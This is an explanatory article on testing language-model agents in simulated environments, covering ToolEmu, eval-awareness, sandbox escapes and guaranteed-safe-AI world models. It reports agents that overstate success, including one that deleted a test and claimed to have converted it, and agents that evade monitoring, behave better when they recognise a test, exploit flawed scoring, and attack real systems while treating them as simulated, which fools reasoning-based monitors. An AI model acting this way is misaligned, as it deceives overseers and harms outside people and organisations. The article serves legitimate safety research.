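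## Simulated worlds for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when another program carries out the commands it writes, such as to send an email or run code, and returns the results as text. The model is the policy, and the simulator is whatever responds to its commands during a test. Nobody has equations for a customer or a company's network, so testers build simulators from stand-ins for them.

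### Stand-ins for tools, networks and people

| Real thing | Stand-in | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| An online service such as email | a *mock tool*, which returns prepared replies | the agent sends a message and then can't find it in the sent folder |
| A company's computers | a *sandbox*, which runs real software on isolated machines | nobody else is using the network |
| A customer | a script, or a second language model playing the part | the customer never changes their mind |
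| Any tool at all | a language model that makes up the tool's replies | a file has different contents the second time the agent opens it |

A sandbox is the closest of these to a console emulator, because it runs the actual software, but it takes a lot of work to build. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, introduced ToolEmu, which takes less work. The language model GPT-4 was given a description of a tool and the agent's command, and it wrote a plausible reply. Another model then checked the whole run for dangerous actions by the agent.

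Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world, and that the rest were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed, which matters more for a guarantee.

Companies with many users can instead compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports such a comparison, made at OpenAI for six models. It covers long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, so on average the tests understated how well the models behaved in use.

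Researchers can also measure failures directly in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about another 2% included severe cases of overstating success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one of them. These figures don't depend on the realism of any simulator, but researchers can collect them only after the agents are in use.

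### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may see signs that it is in a test, such as an empty sent folder or a company that doesn't exist. If those signs change its behaviour, the test can mislead even when every simulated reply is accurate. A tool-assisted speedrun avoids this problem because its inputs are the same on the emulator and on the console.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese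 AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 96% figure alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real use, because one would also need to know how often it suspects a test in real use. A model that suspected a test everywhere would produce the same figure, and its suspicion would give it no reason to behave differently in the two settings.

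A safety bound based on total variation distance becomes useless if an agent can tell tests from real tasks. Suppose the two are equally common and the agent correctly guesses which one it is in 95% of the time. The total variation distance between its observations in tests and in real tasks must then be at least 0.9, so the bound allows the probability of harm to be 90 percentage points higher in real tasks than in tests.

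The evidence on whether recognising an evaluation changes an agent's behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure made a large one. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. This suggests that the models did worse in tests partly because they misjudged what the tests were for.

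A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models found a stronger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts the agent to cheat, and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

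The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment took only a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Even so, the same post describes how a model could look safer than it is by recognizing temptations to cheat. On a benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited the flaws. Peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 mainly avoids temptations that are easy to identify. If so, someone choosing between the models by their benchmark scores would see a threefold difference in honesty that might not exist in ordinary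 use.

An agent's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a statistical bound. Suppose an agent recognises 96% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and fails in a quarter of the rest. It would fail in 1% of test runs but in 25% of real runs, where there is no test to recognise. For this agent, 299 safe test runs, which normally support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, would support a limit of only about 25% in real use.

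Anthropic examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers for signs that it recognizes a test. An investigator uses tools that interpret the internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge scored 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the size of the effect nor its direction. The objection is fair, because suspecting a test could make a model more careful, so that it looks safer than it is, or less careful, so that it looks more dangerous.

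One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Another is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, a behaviour included in Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude. Checking whether such training has worked is hard because the check is also a test. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

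### Test environments with a way out

A dangerous command harms nobody if the simulator it runs in is closed. The assumption that test environments are closed failed several times in 2026, including in July, when OpenAI's agents got out through a package registry.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts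 found no other incidents as serious.

In another test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

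In these incidents the models treated the real world as a simulation, which is the reverse of the usual problem with recognition. Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed what they were told, but changed its view after studying Mythos 5 more closely. When researchers showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model without the context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the run with stronger evidence that it was online. It mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

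*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI test. In simulated copies of that test, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This makes the results of later tests hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated copy of its own most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might stop in a real environment, or they might call that one simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, whatever the model writes about simulations. That seems the safer reading,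 since an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could cause real harm.

A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A speed monitor that relies on wheel rotation fails for the same reason when the wheels lock. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

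Isolation is easier to check than a model's beliefs, and Anthropic thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has since added a program that ends a test when a model unexpectedly gets online or tries aggressively to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found various other configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

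### A proof against a world model

A test shows what an agent did, so its value depends on the agent behaving the same way later. A proof that covers every command the agent could give doesn't have this weakness, because it holds whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as one reason to go beyond testing. It proposes that AI systems carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

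- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how harmful a proposed molecule can be. The world model would predict the molecule's effects on the body, and the verifier would check each proposal before anyone made the molecule. Without a world model, the verifier could check only what the AI writes, such as whether a formula is chemically valid, and not what happens to the patient.

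The world model needs only enough detail to express the specification, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. It should also include its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies, so that people or programs can check both during operation. The proposal also allows for model errors. As in the coupling bound, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe in it stays safe for $n$ real steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Justifying $\epsilon$ is difficult because it must hold for the situations this particular agent brings about, and an optimised agent may seek out the model's mistakes.

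*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
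| 5 | none; the specification holds in every possible world |

A language model that imitates tools, as in ToolEmu, would be at level 1, as would a neural network that predicts a robot's camera images. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

### Whether anyone can build such a model

Critics of this approach say the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Some systems are chaotic, like the simulated walking robots whose motion changed completely after a tiny change in their starting angle. Others depend on facts that nobody has measured. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that also depends on the state of their cells. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges both difficulties. It also says that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both understandable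 and highly accurate, and that such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

It handles human behaviour by over-approximation, which means that the world model allows each person a set of possible behaviours and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but someone still has to choose the set. Almost no medicine is safe if patients in the model may take any dose, but if the model assumes that they follow the instructions on the packet, the guarantee does not hold for those who don't.

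The proposal gives three replies to the objection about complexity. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is correct if the stated uncertainty is large enough, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use. For example, a model of an economy that included all of its uncertainty might permit so many outcomes that the verifier could approve nothing.

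A less convincing reply is that an AI has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if dangerous AI is possible, accurate world models are possible too. But a plan needs accurate predictions only for the path it follows, and the AI can correct its course as it goes, whereas a guarantee has to cover every possible path. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

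One can still reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. seL4's developers defend their published assumptions in much the same way, and this is a good point, because people can check and monitor explicit assumptions. But some approaches have to assume more than others. Showing that an agent with internet access will never cause serious harm requires being right about everyone it might contact, while showing that an agent can't reach the internet requires being right only about a few machines and cables.

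The history of bridge engineering gives the proposal some support, because engineers made bridges much safer without a perfect model of steel or wind. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. However, an AI system or a person attacking it might deliberately search for weak points, unlike the wind acting on a bridge.

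### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, has funded research on this approach since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

Both plans have changed. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because the programme's leadership had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities that phase was meant to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, states that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.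 Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

Its first target is cybersecurity, where the world model describes software and hardware that people designed and can inspect. There is already evidence that the approach works. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was how much work the proofs took, which AI can now reduce. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects worth £22 million that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. One of their goals is to contain AI agents.

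The programme runs until the end of 2027 and aims to move on to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects the burden to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For models of the climate, epidemics and economies, the revised thesis suggests that verification may have to settle for consistency rather than correctness.
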